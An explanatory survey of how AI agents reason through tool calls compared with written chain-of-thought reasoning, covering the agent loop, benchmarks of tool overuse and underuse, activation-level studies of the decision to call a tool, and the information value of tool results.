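# Reasoning through tool use in AI agents, and how it differs from internal chain-of-thought reasoning

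## Background: written reasoning, tool calls and the agent loop

A language model is a program that continues text, and an AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running code, searching the web, and reading or changing files. An agent can work on a problem by writing out steps of reasoning, or by taking an action and using the result to decide what to do next. Most current agents alternate between the two, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. This section introduces the terms needed to distinguish them, starting with how a model produces text.

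### Tokens and written steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each mapped to an integer in the model's vocabulary. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's description of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) explains that software turns the prompt into tokens, samples new tokens from the model one at a time, and turns them back into text. Each new token joins the sequence before the model computes the next. The model's context is everything it reads at a given moment. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

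To produce one token, the model passes numbers called activations up through a fixed number of layers, which is the same for completing a proverb as for solving a hard arithmetic problem. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result at the top gets back to the bottom only when the model emits a token and then reads it. A model that has to answer at once must therefore get from question to answer in one pass through the layers. If it writes intermediate steps first, each written token starts a new pass that can use the earlier results. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this effect as iterative computation, in which the model reuses its internal representations across tokens.

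A chain of thought, or written reasoning, is text in which a model works through a problem step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27. When the prompt included worked examples, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer. Such prompts more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models in the study on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They helped very little or lowered scores on problems that take a single step.

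Wei and colleagues tried to determine whether a chain of thought helps because of the extra computation or because of the content of its steps. They had models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters. The extra tokens brought no real improvement, and neither did writing the chain of thought after the answer. For these models, extra tokens were not enough, and the steps had to contain something the model could use later. The models had not been trained to use dots, so the test leaves open whether another model could make use of blank tokens.

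### What "internal" means

A chain of thought is text, made of the same kind of tokens as the answer, so the common name "internal reasoning" can mislead. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, complains that the industry has made reasoning traces sound exotic when they "really are just text". Training teaches the model to put its scratch work between special marker tokens, and software then routes the text between them into a separate stream.

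Many vendors offer this as a thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes its reasoning in a separate section before it answers or acts. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, the thinking section is generated content like the rest of the response. Developers who use these models see at most a summary of it. A chain of thought is internal because nothing outside the model contributes to it once the model has started writing, whether or not a reader can see it. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) object in *ReAct* that such reasoning is "not grounded in the external world". If the model misremembers a date, only the model itself can catch the mistake in the lines that follow.

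Activations are internal in a stricter sense. A model can add two small numbers, or settle on a likely cause for an error, entirely in its activations and let the result influence the next token without ever writing it down. Formal treatments sometimes run this together with written reasoning. A survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) splits an agent's behaviour into an internal thought $z_t$, which depends on the history $h_t$, and an external action $a_t$, which depends on both:

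$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The split between thinking and acting is useful, but the survey uses $z_t$ for "latent plans, optionally verbalized as chain-of-thought", which groups written reasoning with reasoning that exists only in the model's activations. An experimenter can read, delete or replace a written chain of thought. Studying activations requires quite different methods, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

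### A tool call from start to finish

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model. The model uses the tool by generating the function's name and arguments, so a tool call is also text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own," so other software has to execute the call.

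The harness is the software that builds the prompt, carries out the model's tool calls and selects what history the model receives. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

Bolin follows one call through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model this request together with instructions and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model writes some reasoning and then a structured request to use the shell tool with the command `cat README.md` in a given directory. Generation then stops. The harness runs the command and appends its output, called the observation, to the conversation, with an identifier that ties it to the request. The harness then sends the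 model the old prompt with the reasoning, the request and the observation added at the end, and the model continues. It may make another call, or hundreds. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a call.

An observation can be an error message. *ToRL* (2025), an early system that trained models with a code interpreter in the loop, deliberately returned these messages to the model on the hypothesis that they would help it write correct code on the next attempt.

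The harness affects results because it sits between the model and everything else. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that the performance people attribute to a model is often that of the whole system, since changing the available commands or the form of the feedback can alter the outcome even when the model stays the same. This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison between a model with tools and the same model without them.

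### Notation for a run

The usual notation comes from Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, who trained models to mix reasoning with code on mathematical problems. They write $r$ for a stretch of written reasoning, $a$ for an action, meaning a tool call, and $o$ for the observation that the tool returns. A complete run is a trajectory:

$$\tau = r_1\, a_1\, o_1\, r_2\, a_2\, o_2 \ldots r_n$$

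where the last stretch of reasoning contains the answer. Given a problem $q$, each round has the same form:

$$r_i \sim P(\cdot \mid q, r_1 a_1 o_1 \ldots o_{i-1}), \qquad a_i \sim P(\cdot \mid q, r_1 a_1 o_1 \ldots o_{i-1}, r_i), \qquad o_i = E(a_i)$$

The reasoning and the call come from the model's own probability distribution $P$. The observation comes from the environment $E$, and the model influences it only through its choice of $a_i$. If the model isn't allowed to act, the process reduces to a plain chain of thought. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) likewise treats reasoning without tools as a special case of the general process.

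Yao and colleagues make the same distinction, but they treat a thought as a kind of action that only lengthens the context. It doesn't change the environment, so it brings back no observation.

In the formula above, $o_i$ depends only on the current call. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, it also depends on the state of the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the code runs, because variables from earlier calls persist there. Similarly, when an agent edits files, what a command returns at step ten can depend on what the agent changed at step four.

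The reasoning $r_i$ can also be empty. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a model asked for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. In one version, the model reasons once at the start, calls a calculator, and then queries a database with no written reasoning in between. In the other, it also writes a short passage after each result. Reasoning between calls as well as before the first is called interleaved reasoning. Both versions make the same calls and reach the same answer, which suggests that the text between calls is sometimes dispensable, although a two-step sales question is a very easy case.

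### Computing tools and information tools

The sales question also involves two different kinds of tool call. The calculator is a computing tool, which means its output follows from its input. It returned 7,500 for 150 × 50, a result the model could have worked out in writing. The database is an information tool, which returns facts the model did not have. It returned an average of 5,200, which the model could not have worked out in writing because the figure was not in the model or its context.

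A computing tool can add accuracy and speed. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured the gain in accuracy from a method now known as program-aided reasoning, in which the model writes a program and a Python interpreter computes the answer. They replaced one number in each GSM8K word problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, leaving the structure of the problem unchanged. The model's score fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with a written chain of thought, and from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs. They then compared 25 pairs of chains of thought, each pair answering the same question with small and with large numbers, and found nearly identical written steps in 16 pairs. The sample is small, but together with the scores it indicates that the model mostly still chose the right steps and got the arithmetic wrong.

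*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter will run a program that misstates the problem without correcting the mistake, so the error carries over into the answer.

The two kinds of tool are harder to separate in practice than in the sales example. Wang and colleagues sort tools by whether they perceive the environment, act on it or compute, and note that many do more than one of these. A search engine computes which documents match a query and also fetches documents the model has never read. A Python interpreter is a computing tool when it multiplies two numbers from the prompt and an information tool when it opens an unread file. The label therefore applies to a particular call in a particular context. Tools that act, for instance by editing a file or sending a message, may return almost nothing at the time. They contribute to the agent's reasoning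 later, when another call shows what the change did.

### An example: repairing a failing program

Suppose a user gives an agent the following function without its test, says that the test fails, and asks the agent to fix the function.

```python
def average(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total / len(prices)
```

With written reasoning alone, the model can trace the function line by line and work out how it might fail. If the list is empty, the last line divides by zero. If the prices are text instead of numbers, as they would be straight from a data file, the addition fails. The function might also run and return a number that the test does not expect. Each of these deductions is sound, but the model cannot tell which failure occurred, however long it reasons. It could write a defensive version that handles every case, but it would have to guess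 whether an unreadable price should count as zero or be left out of the average, because the right choice depends on a test it has not seen.

Now give the same model a shell and a file editor.

| Round | Written reasoning ($r$) | Call ($a$) | Observation ($o$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty list is the likeliest cause. Run the test to check. | Run the test | Type error at `total += p`: a number plus a piece of text |
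| 2 | The prices arrive as text. Find out where they come from. | Print the test and its data file | The test expects 4.00; the file holds 4.50, 3.50 and "n/a" |
| 3 | Convert the entries to numbers, skip "n/a" and divide by the number kept: (4.50 + 3.50) / 2 = 4.00. | Edit the function and rerun the test | Test passed |
| 4 | Tell the user what was wrong. | none | none |

The first observation showed that the model's guess was wrong, and the second call would have made little sense without that result. The run counts as reasoning through tool use because each call depends on the results before it, so a fixed script that ran the same commands in the same order would not count.

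In round 1, the test was an information tool because its outcome depended on files the model had not read. By round 3, the function, the test and the data were all in the context, and the model had already worked out in writing that the answer should be 4.00. (Dividing by the length of the full list would have given 2.67.) The second test run was therefore close to a computing tool. It checked the model's prediction and would also have caught a mistake in the edit.

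If the user had pasted in the test and the data file at the start, a chain of thought could have found this repair without any tool calls. The calls mostly supplied facts. It is harder to tell where the plan came from. According to the table, it came from the written reasoning, but a model could send the same edit in round 3 without writing anything first. It would then have worked out the repair in its activations or in the text of the edit itself, and the calls and observations would be the same.

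### Origins

Researchers had trained models to write intermediate steps before 2022. In January of that year, Wei and colleagues showed that a large model would do this without extra training when given eight worked examples in the prompt. In October, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which prompted a model to alternate thoughts with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia article. They found that the benefit over a plain chain of thought varied with the task. Program-aided reasoning followed in November. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, at the end, and the model never saw the output, so this was not yet a loop. In February 2023, *Toolformer*, by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, moved tool use from the prompt into training. The model learned to begin a tool call in the middle of a sentence. The software then interrupted generation, inserted the result and let the model continue.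 In the main tests, the researchers allowed only one call per input because they were concerned that the model would keep calling tools and never answer.

The next change was reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts instead of supplying examples to copy. In March 2025, *ToRL* applied it to models that had a code interpreter but no prior training on worked examples of tool use. A month later, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools and to reason about when to use them. Their system card describes them as using tools "in their chains of thought", for example to search the web or run Python partway through a line of reasoning. This has since become common. On Anthropic's current models, interleaved reasoning is automatic when thinking is set to adaptive, which lets the model determine how much to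 think. Anthropic no longer lets developers turn thinking off on several of these models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

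## How a model decides whether to call a tool

At each step of the agent loop, the model reads the request or the latest observation, then either starts a tool call or writes to the user. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent methods, divides this decision into when to call a tool, which tool to select and what arguments to give it. A model that doesn't call a tool may need to ask for missing information or say that it can't meet the request. If someone asks for a flight without giving a date, an agent with a booking tool should ask for the date, while an agent with only a weather tool should say that it can't book flights. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models through their activations, includes 3,109 decisions of this kind. The right choice is a tool call in 1,226 of them, a clarifying question in 873, and no call in the other 1,010, where none of the available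 tools can meet the request.

Stopping is the same decision with a longer context, since a message in place of a call ends the loop.

### A choice of next token

In many models a special marker token opens every tool call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, use this to turn the decision into something they can measure: the model calls a tool if the marker is its most probable first token, and answers directly if some ordinary word is. Write $h$ for the context, $c$ for the marker, $n$ for the tool's name and $x$ for the arguments. The probability of a particular call is then

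$$P(c, n, x \mid h) = P(c \mid h)\cdot P(n \mid h, c)\cdot P(x \mid h, c, n)$$

The three factors correspond to whether to call a tool, which tool to use and what input to give it. The model computes all three as it does for any other text, and no separate component compares the options. If the model writes reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of $h$ and can make a call more or less likely.

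What the harness puts in the context also matters a great deal. Gong and colleagues separated the standard prompt for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into its parts and measured the average probability of a tool call on 200 coding tasks. They worded each task either neutrally or as a request for discussion.

| What the prompt contains | Neutral request | Request for discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
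| The same without the format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| The same without the tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template shows the model how to write a call. With nothing else in the prompt, the model called a tool almost regardless of what the user wanted. Adding tool descriptions made its decision depend on the request, but part of this effect came from the added length, since filler text of the same length had some of the same effect. Empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls, so the template leads to calls only when there is a task.

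Models also call tools that cannot help. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a standard test in which every available tool is irrelevant to the question. Leading commercial models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and open models in 62.5%.

### The knowledge-boundary rule

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, propose a rule for when a model should call. They treat written reasoning and tool calls as two ways of getting knowledge, one from the model's own weights and one from the world. The knowledge boundary separates what a model can answer from its weights and context from what it cannot. An agent behaves optimally, they argue, when it reasons on the near side of that line and calls tools only on the far side. A revised version of the paper, which names the framework the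 Theory of Agent, states the rule as a threshold:

$$a_t \in \begin{cases} \text{reasoning} & \text{if } p_t(q) \ge \alpha \\ \text{tool calls} & \text{if } p_t(q) < \alpha \end{cases}$$

Here $p_t(q)$ is the agent's estimate, at step $t$, of its chance of solving task $q$ by reasoning alone, and $\alpha$ is a cut-off that the designer chooses. The estimate can rise during a run. For instance, the agent that repaired the failing function started outside its boundary and moved inside it after it printed the test and the data file.

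For information tools the rule is hard to fault, since no amount of reasoning will supply a missing fact. The arguments for the "only" are weaker. Wang and colleagues hold that each task demands a minimum of effort $E^\star$, which an agent can divide between reasoning and calling but cannot reduce:

$$E_{\text{int}} + E_{\text{ext}} \ge E^\star$$

If the total is fixed, though, the inequality gives no reason to prefer one kind of effort over the other. It is also unclear what units of effort would make the inequality true for a calculator, which instantly squares a forty-digit number, while a model would have to write out a long multiplication.

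They also argue that an agent never gets better at work it could do itself if it hands that work off. *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the revised paper, compares a student who practises closed-book with one who looks everything up. The comparison fits a model in training, but a deployed model's weights don't change when it works through a problem, so practice doesn't improve it unless someone later trains it on a record of that work.

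### Costs, checks and doubtful boundaries

An older way to frame the decision is to ask what a call is worth. *ToolGate* (2026), a method for filtering the tool calls of agents that work with images, treats it as a value-of-information problem, in which an agent should look for evidence only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. Zeng and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{no tool}})$$

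where $R$ is the value of a correct answer, $C$ is the cost of each route and $\lambda$ is how much the designer cares about cost. The knowledge-boundary rule looks only at the second probability on the left, and this can mislead it in both directions. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.8. A model that is right 90% of the time alone and 99% with a calculator should call, but the rule tells it to reason. A model that is right 10% of the time alone and 12% with a search engine should save its money, but the rule tells it to search.

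Models often need help that a tool call doesn't provide. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguished a model's need for help from how much a tool would help, and measured both by running each question with and without the tool. One task asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and things mentioned in real chat logs. Without web search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell short of a high factuality score on 350 of them. Search improved only 154 of those 350, so the model's need for help was a poor guide to whether a call would help.

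The 2026 summary of the Theory of Agent partly accepts the point about cost. It weights reasoning by a ratio $\beta$, the cost of reasoning divided by the cost of calling, and grants that immediate delegation "can be perfectly rational" when reasoning costs much more than calling. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the word "ONLY" in the title. It leaves a weaker requirement, that an agent should delegate because the costs favour it and not out of a habit learned in training.

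The rule works less well for tool calls that check what a model already believes. The 2025 version of the theory assumes for simplicity that everything a model knows is accurate, which would leave nothing to check, but real models make confident mistakes. A programmer who is fairly sure of a fix still runs the tests, because running them takes far less effort than dealing with a broken release. Under the rule, an agent above its threshold would skip the tests, even though they could reveal that its confidence was misplaced.

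Research on agents that take consequential actions suggests that checking too little is a practical problem. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) examined ten combinations of model and harness and found that failures often came from incomplete investigation or premature action. Agents sometimes went ahead even when the experimenters had withheld the decisive evidence. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready before it answers or acts. If the evidence isn't ready, the agent should gather more, or rearrange or probe what it has. The idea comes from research on people, who turn a Rubik's Cube around to see the far side before making a move.

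Checking with an unreliable tool can also make an answer worse. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored high without help on the remaining 150 descriptions, and searching made its results worse on 48 of them. Checking is therefore much easier to justify with a test suite than with search results.

The rule also needs an estimate of the boundary, which is blurred. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) adds an "uncertain region" between known and unknown. One of its methods samples several answers to the same question and measures confidence by how much they agree. The other scores the answers against the correct one, which works for building training data but not for an agent in use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the boundary directly. Their rule and the cost condition both use probabilities that the model has to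 estimate, so how well either would work depends on those estimates.

### Overuse and underuse

Zeng and colleagues measured the boundary of what a model can do alone and compared it with the model's tool use. For each problem in GSM8K's test set and in two years of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, they had a model write 1,024 independent answers without tools. They used the share of correct answers as a measure of its ability on that problem. They then gave the model a Python interpreter, ran it eight times on each problem and counted its calls to the interpreter.

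The number of tool calls stayed roughly level as unaided accuracy rose, whereas it would have fallen if models followed the rule. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on problems it nearly always solved unaided, and the interpreter lowered its score on those it solved unaided more than about 80% of the time. On problems where its unaided accuracy was under 20%, it often made no calls, and Gemini 3 behaved similarly. Tools helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it solved unaided between 20% and 40% of the time.

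The researchers also ran a coarser comparison on more models. They counted a GSM8K problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem in at least half of eight attempts without tools, and as hard otherwise. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 tool calls on easy problems and 0.58 on hard ones. Access to tools raised their accuracy on the hard problems from 16% to 46% and lowered it on the easy ones from 93% to 86%. The sorting may account for part of both changes. A problem that a model solved five times out of eight by luck counts as easy, and the model would tend to do worse on it in a second round, with or without tools. The first experiment is more convincing because it used 1,024 samples, which almost eliminates this effect.

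Many of the extra calls were unnecessary. When Zeng and colleagues trained ReTool-32B, a model built for tool use, to prefer correct runs with few calls, its calls per GSM8K problem fell from 2.5 to 0.5 and its accuracy rose from 87% to 94%. Training that rewards only a correct final answer tends to increase the number of calls. All of these results concern Python and mathematics, where a capable model can often do without the tool, and results for search could differ.

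Wu and colleagues tested search on describing entities. They compared a model that never searched, one that always searched, one that decided for itself, and a baseline that made the best choice for each question in hindsight.

| Model | Never | Always | Own decision (share of calls) | Best in hindsight (share of calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
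| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

None of the seven models in the study scored higher by choosing when to search than it would have by searching every time, although some made many fewer calls. Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither was really choosing. The hindsight column overstates what a better policy could achieve because it takes the higher of two noisy scores for every question, so some of the gain is luck. Even so, GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from searching every time, while the hindsight policy gained nine points by searching on 39% of the questions.

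These experiments can't tell whether a model misjudges its need for a tool or judges it correctly and calls anyway. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, built a benchmark to separate the two. It has 1,076 tasks in three regions: external tasks that require tools, internal tasks such as translation that require none, and hybrid tasks that combine them, such as asking for the capital of France and today's weather there. In one condition the model may not act and has to name the tools it would need. In the other it works on the task normally, and the researchers record which tools it uses. They score each set of tools $X$ against the correct set $T$ by their overlap:

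$$J(X,T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}$$

For internal tasks, the correct set of tools is empty, so a model scores 1 if it uses no tools and 0 if it uses any. The results for GPT-5.5, one of 18 models in the study, show the general pattern.

| Region | Tasks | Naming the tools needed | Tools actually used | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 310 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 95.8% |
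| Hybrid | 368 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 84.8% |
| Internal | 398 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 86.7% |

GPT-5.5 used at least one tool on about two thirds of the tasks that needed none. On 45% of those tasks, it called a tool even though it had correctly answered that none was necessary.

On external tasks, models usually named the right tools, and the more common failure was not using them. Without a thinking stage, Qwen3-235B named the right tools for nearly all of these tasks but then failed to use the right set on 44% of them. The version that reasons first failed in this way on 4%. Li and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the gap between naming the right tools and using them in most model families, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the highest failure rate of all, at 45%. Written reasoning therefore seems to help many models use the tools they can already identify, but it doesn't guarantee that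 they will. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5 refrain from using tools on internal tasks. The model used none on 23% of those tasks without thinking and on only 14% with it.

Li and colleagues set the regions in advance, according to whether a tool supplies something language models in general lack, such as live data or access to private records. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they did not measure the boundary for each model, so some of the "unnecessary" calls may have helped a weaker model. The two conditions also differ in that the model is asked directly whether it needs a tool in only one of them. In ordinary use nobody asks, and a model that would answer correctly may never write anything about whether it needs a tool.

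Something similar happens when an agent should stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents questions to answer from small knowledge bases and deliberately made the sources fail, so the experimenters knew at each step whether a result had helped and whether the source would recover. The agents often stated in their next thought that a result was useless, but this rarely led them to stop.

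### A direction in the activations

Gong and colleagues looked inside the model for the decision to call a tool. Agent prompts run to hundreds of tokens, any of which might influence that decision, so they needed a way to change it while leaving almost everything else the same. They found that changing one verb was enough. Qwen3-8B opened a tool call when asked to *write* a function but replied in text when asked to *discuss* it. They built 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in this verb, keeping only pairs where the switch changed the model's first token, and set 200 aside for testing.

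To locate the difference, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the "discuss" prompt, replaced the activations at one layer and one token position with those from the matching "write" prompt, and let the model continue. In the lower layers, the swap had the most effect at the verb. In higher layers, it had the most effect at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its response. At layer 24, replacing the activations at that position produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt.

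They then averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt over 300 pairs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h(x_i^{\text{write}}) - h(x_i^{\text{discuss}})\right]$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations at layer 24 and the last position. The result, $\mu$, is a direction in the space of activations. When they added it on held-out "discuss" prompts, the share of tool calls went from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on "write" prompts had the opposite effect.

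The transfer tests are stronger evidence, because this result could have reflected only the verbs in coding requests. The same direction switched calls on and off in all 100 test pairs for each of web search, database queries and sending email, although the researchers adjusted the length of $\mu$ for each new domain. A random direction of equal length changed nothing. On requests that imply a task without using a command verb, subtracting the direction removed 93% of calls. The direction had less control over calls in long customer-service runs for a telecom company, with 16 to 43 tools available. Adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it removed 37% of calls.

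Gong and colleagues repeated the work on six more models of 4 to 24 billion parameters, computing a separate direction for each. The method worked in all six, but less well in Granite 3.3 8B, where it switched the decision in 43% of cases in the new domains.

The evidence suggests that "discuss" suppresses tool calls more than "write" triggers them. The prompt already inclines the model towards calling a tool, as the experiment with the format template showed, and "write" largely leaves that inclination in place. "Discuss" activates features that push against it, which is what the researchers mean by suppression. To compare the two, they approximated the output of layers 20 to 23 as a sum of 655,360 simple features. Features more active on "discuss" prompts accounted for about twice as much of the difference as features more active on "write" prompts. Switching off five of the suppressing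 features raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts to 25.5%, with the wording unchanged. This is good evidence that these features hold calls back and that many others contribute.

A default toward calling tools would help explain why the number of calls changes so little with difficulty. If the model makes a call unless something stops it, then even when it can solve the problem alone, it needs a signal of that ability strong enough to override the prompt. No one has yet tested this link. The verbs in the experiment indicate what the user wants, not whether the model needs help. The study's main analysis also used Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, and the study covers only whether the model opens a call, not which tool it chooses or what arguments it passes.

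Other researchers have looked for signs of need in a model's activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether the next step required a tool. The probes were right on about 75% of 1,993 steps for GPT-OSS and 71% of 1,821 for Gemma. Wu and colleagues trained a similar probe on measured need, and it was generally more accurate than the model's statement about whether it needed help. The activations therefore hold more information about need than the model's statements do. Probes for utility, meaning whether the tool would help, did not work reliably, which is not very surprising because utility depends on what the search engine will return.

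### Correcting decisions from inside

If a wrong decision is visible in the activations, it might be possible to fix it there. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) tests this with four possible decisions: answer, call a tool, ask for clarification or decline. The method handles each kind of mistake separately, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. A probe reads the activations and flags an input when they resemble those of a given mistake. The software then runs the input again and adds a direction specific to that mistake to the activations at an earlier layer. Unflagged inputs go through unchanged.

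On 548 test questions, the intervention corrected 92 of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions and made 13 correct ones wrong. Because a model has four options, moving it away from one mistake can lead it to another. Qwen3-8B called a tool 87 times when it should have declined. The intervention changed 52 of those decisions, 38 to correctly declining and 14 to a different error. None of 59 random directions of the same strength did as well, so the gain came from the specific direction rather than from disturbing the model.

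The method can break many decisions that were already correct. In Phi-3.5-mini it produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it also broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions that the probe flagged. Li and Li could not show for any model that the method broke only a small share of the correct decisions it touched. They also found that the probe worked about equally well across the middle layers, while the intervention became much less effective in the later ones.

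## What a tool result adds, and how a model uses it

The value of a tool result depends on whether the model could have produced it alone. Written reasoning works out what the model's weights and context already imply. A computing tool does the same kind of work more reliably, but only an information tool can add a fact that is in neither the weights nor the context.

### Information and computation

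The failing function from the repair example shows how to put a number on this difference. Suppose the agent has read `average(prices)` but neither the test nor the data, and considers four causes equally likely:

- The list is empty, so the function crashes when it divides by zero.
- The prices are text, so it crashes when it tries to add them.
- The test expects a rounded result, and the function returns too many decimals.
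- The test expects prices of zero to be left out, and the function returns too low an average.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. For causes with probabilities $p_i$, the total is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Four equally likely causes amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. If the agent runs the test and learns only whether the function crashed or returned a wrong number, two equally likely causes remain either way, so the result has removed 1 bit and left 1. The full error message in the original example would have removed both bits, because a type error at `total += p` fits only one of the four causes.

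Some checks give the agent less information. Checking only whether the list is empty identifies the cause one time in four. Otherwise, three possible causes remain, which leaves about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so this check provides 0.81 bits of information. Rerunning the test to see whether it still fails provides none, since all four causes would make it fail.

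The same measure shows why written reasoning cannot replace the run while the deciding file is unread. Let $X$ be the cause, $C$ the context and $R$ the reasoning. The model produces $R$ from $C$ and its fixed weights. There is some randomness in how it samples tokens, but that randomness has nothing to do with the file. Given $C$, then, the reasoning carries no further information about the cause:

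$$I(X; R \mid C) = 0$$

Here $I$ is the average number of bits of uncertainty that reading $R$ would remove. A long chain of thought may still make the model more confident in one cause, but that confidence would have no basis.

The argument is limited because it assumes a perfect reasoner who already sees everything that $C$ implies, and a real model does not. If the prompt includes the code that loads the prices, and that code never converts them to numbers, the model already has the evidence but may need several written steps to notice it. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of program repair with and without running code, describes 12 successful repairs by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. In all 12, the model read the source and went straight to the edit without running the program to reproduce the bug.

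The agent also uses reasoning to choose the test. It read the function to work out the four possible causes and the result each would produce. Without these, it could not tell whether a run would be informative.

By this measure, a calculator's result adds zero bits, because the numbers being multiplied already determine their product. The result is still useful, as written reasoning is, because the model has not yet worked out everything its context implies.

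### Acting to find out

Running a test is useful for what the agent learns, since the test itself does not repair the program. Cognitive scientists call this kind of action epistemic. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. They distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring the player closer to the goal, from epistemic actions, which uncover information that is "hidden or hard to compute mentally".

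A Tetris player might move a shape to the left edge of the screen and then back again. The player may learn from this where the shape will land, but the board hasn't changed and there is less time to place the shape, which drops one square every tenth or fifth of a second. Kirsh and Maglio compared people with a model that first picks a place for each shape and then makes only the moves needed to get it there, and found that people rotated the shapes more than such a plan requires.

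Kirsh and Maglio's definition covers both information tools, which reveal hidden information, and computing tools, which work out information that is hard to compute. An agent's closest equivalent to the Tetris move is to add a line that prints a variable, run the program and delete the line. The files end up unchanged, so a planner that tracked only the files would treat all three steps as waste. They concluded that planning has to account for what the agent knows as well as the state of the world.

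Many actions both change something and provide information. In round 3 of the repair, the agent edited the function and reran the test in one call, which showed whether the edit worked.

Getting information usually takes only time or money, but it can also remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Donghua Zhang, 2026) tests agents in 60 small worlds where they can read records and then travel back in time once. Whatever an agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can lock the fact it needs to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other models made this mistake in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes. Attaching a reminder to every record removed most of these mistakes in three of the four models, which suggests that those three could work out the danger but rarely did so without a reminder. The setting is artificial, but opening a message can have a similar effect when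 it marks the message as read for everyone else.

### Predict, run, compare, revise

An agent checks its own answer by taking an epistemic action. It predicts a result, runs a tool and compares the actual result with the prediction. In the repair, the rerun returned 4.00, as the model had predicted, so there was nothing to revise. If the function had returned 2.67, the model could have inferred that the total of 8.00 was right but the edit had divided it by 3 instead of 2.

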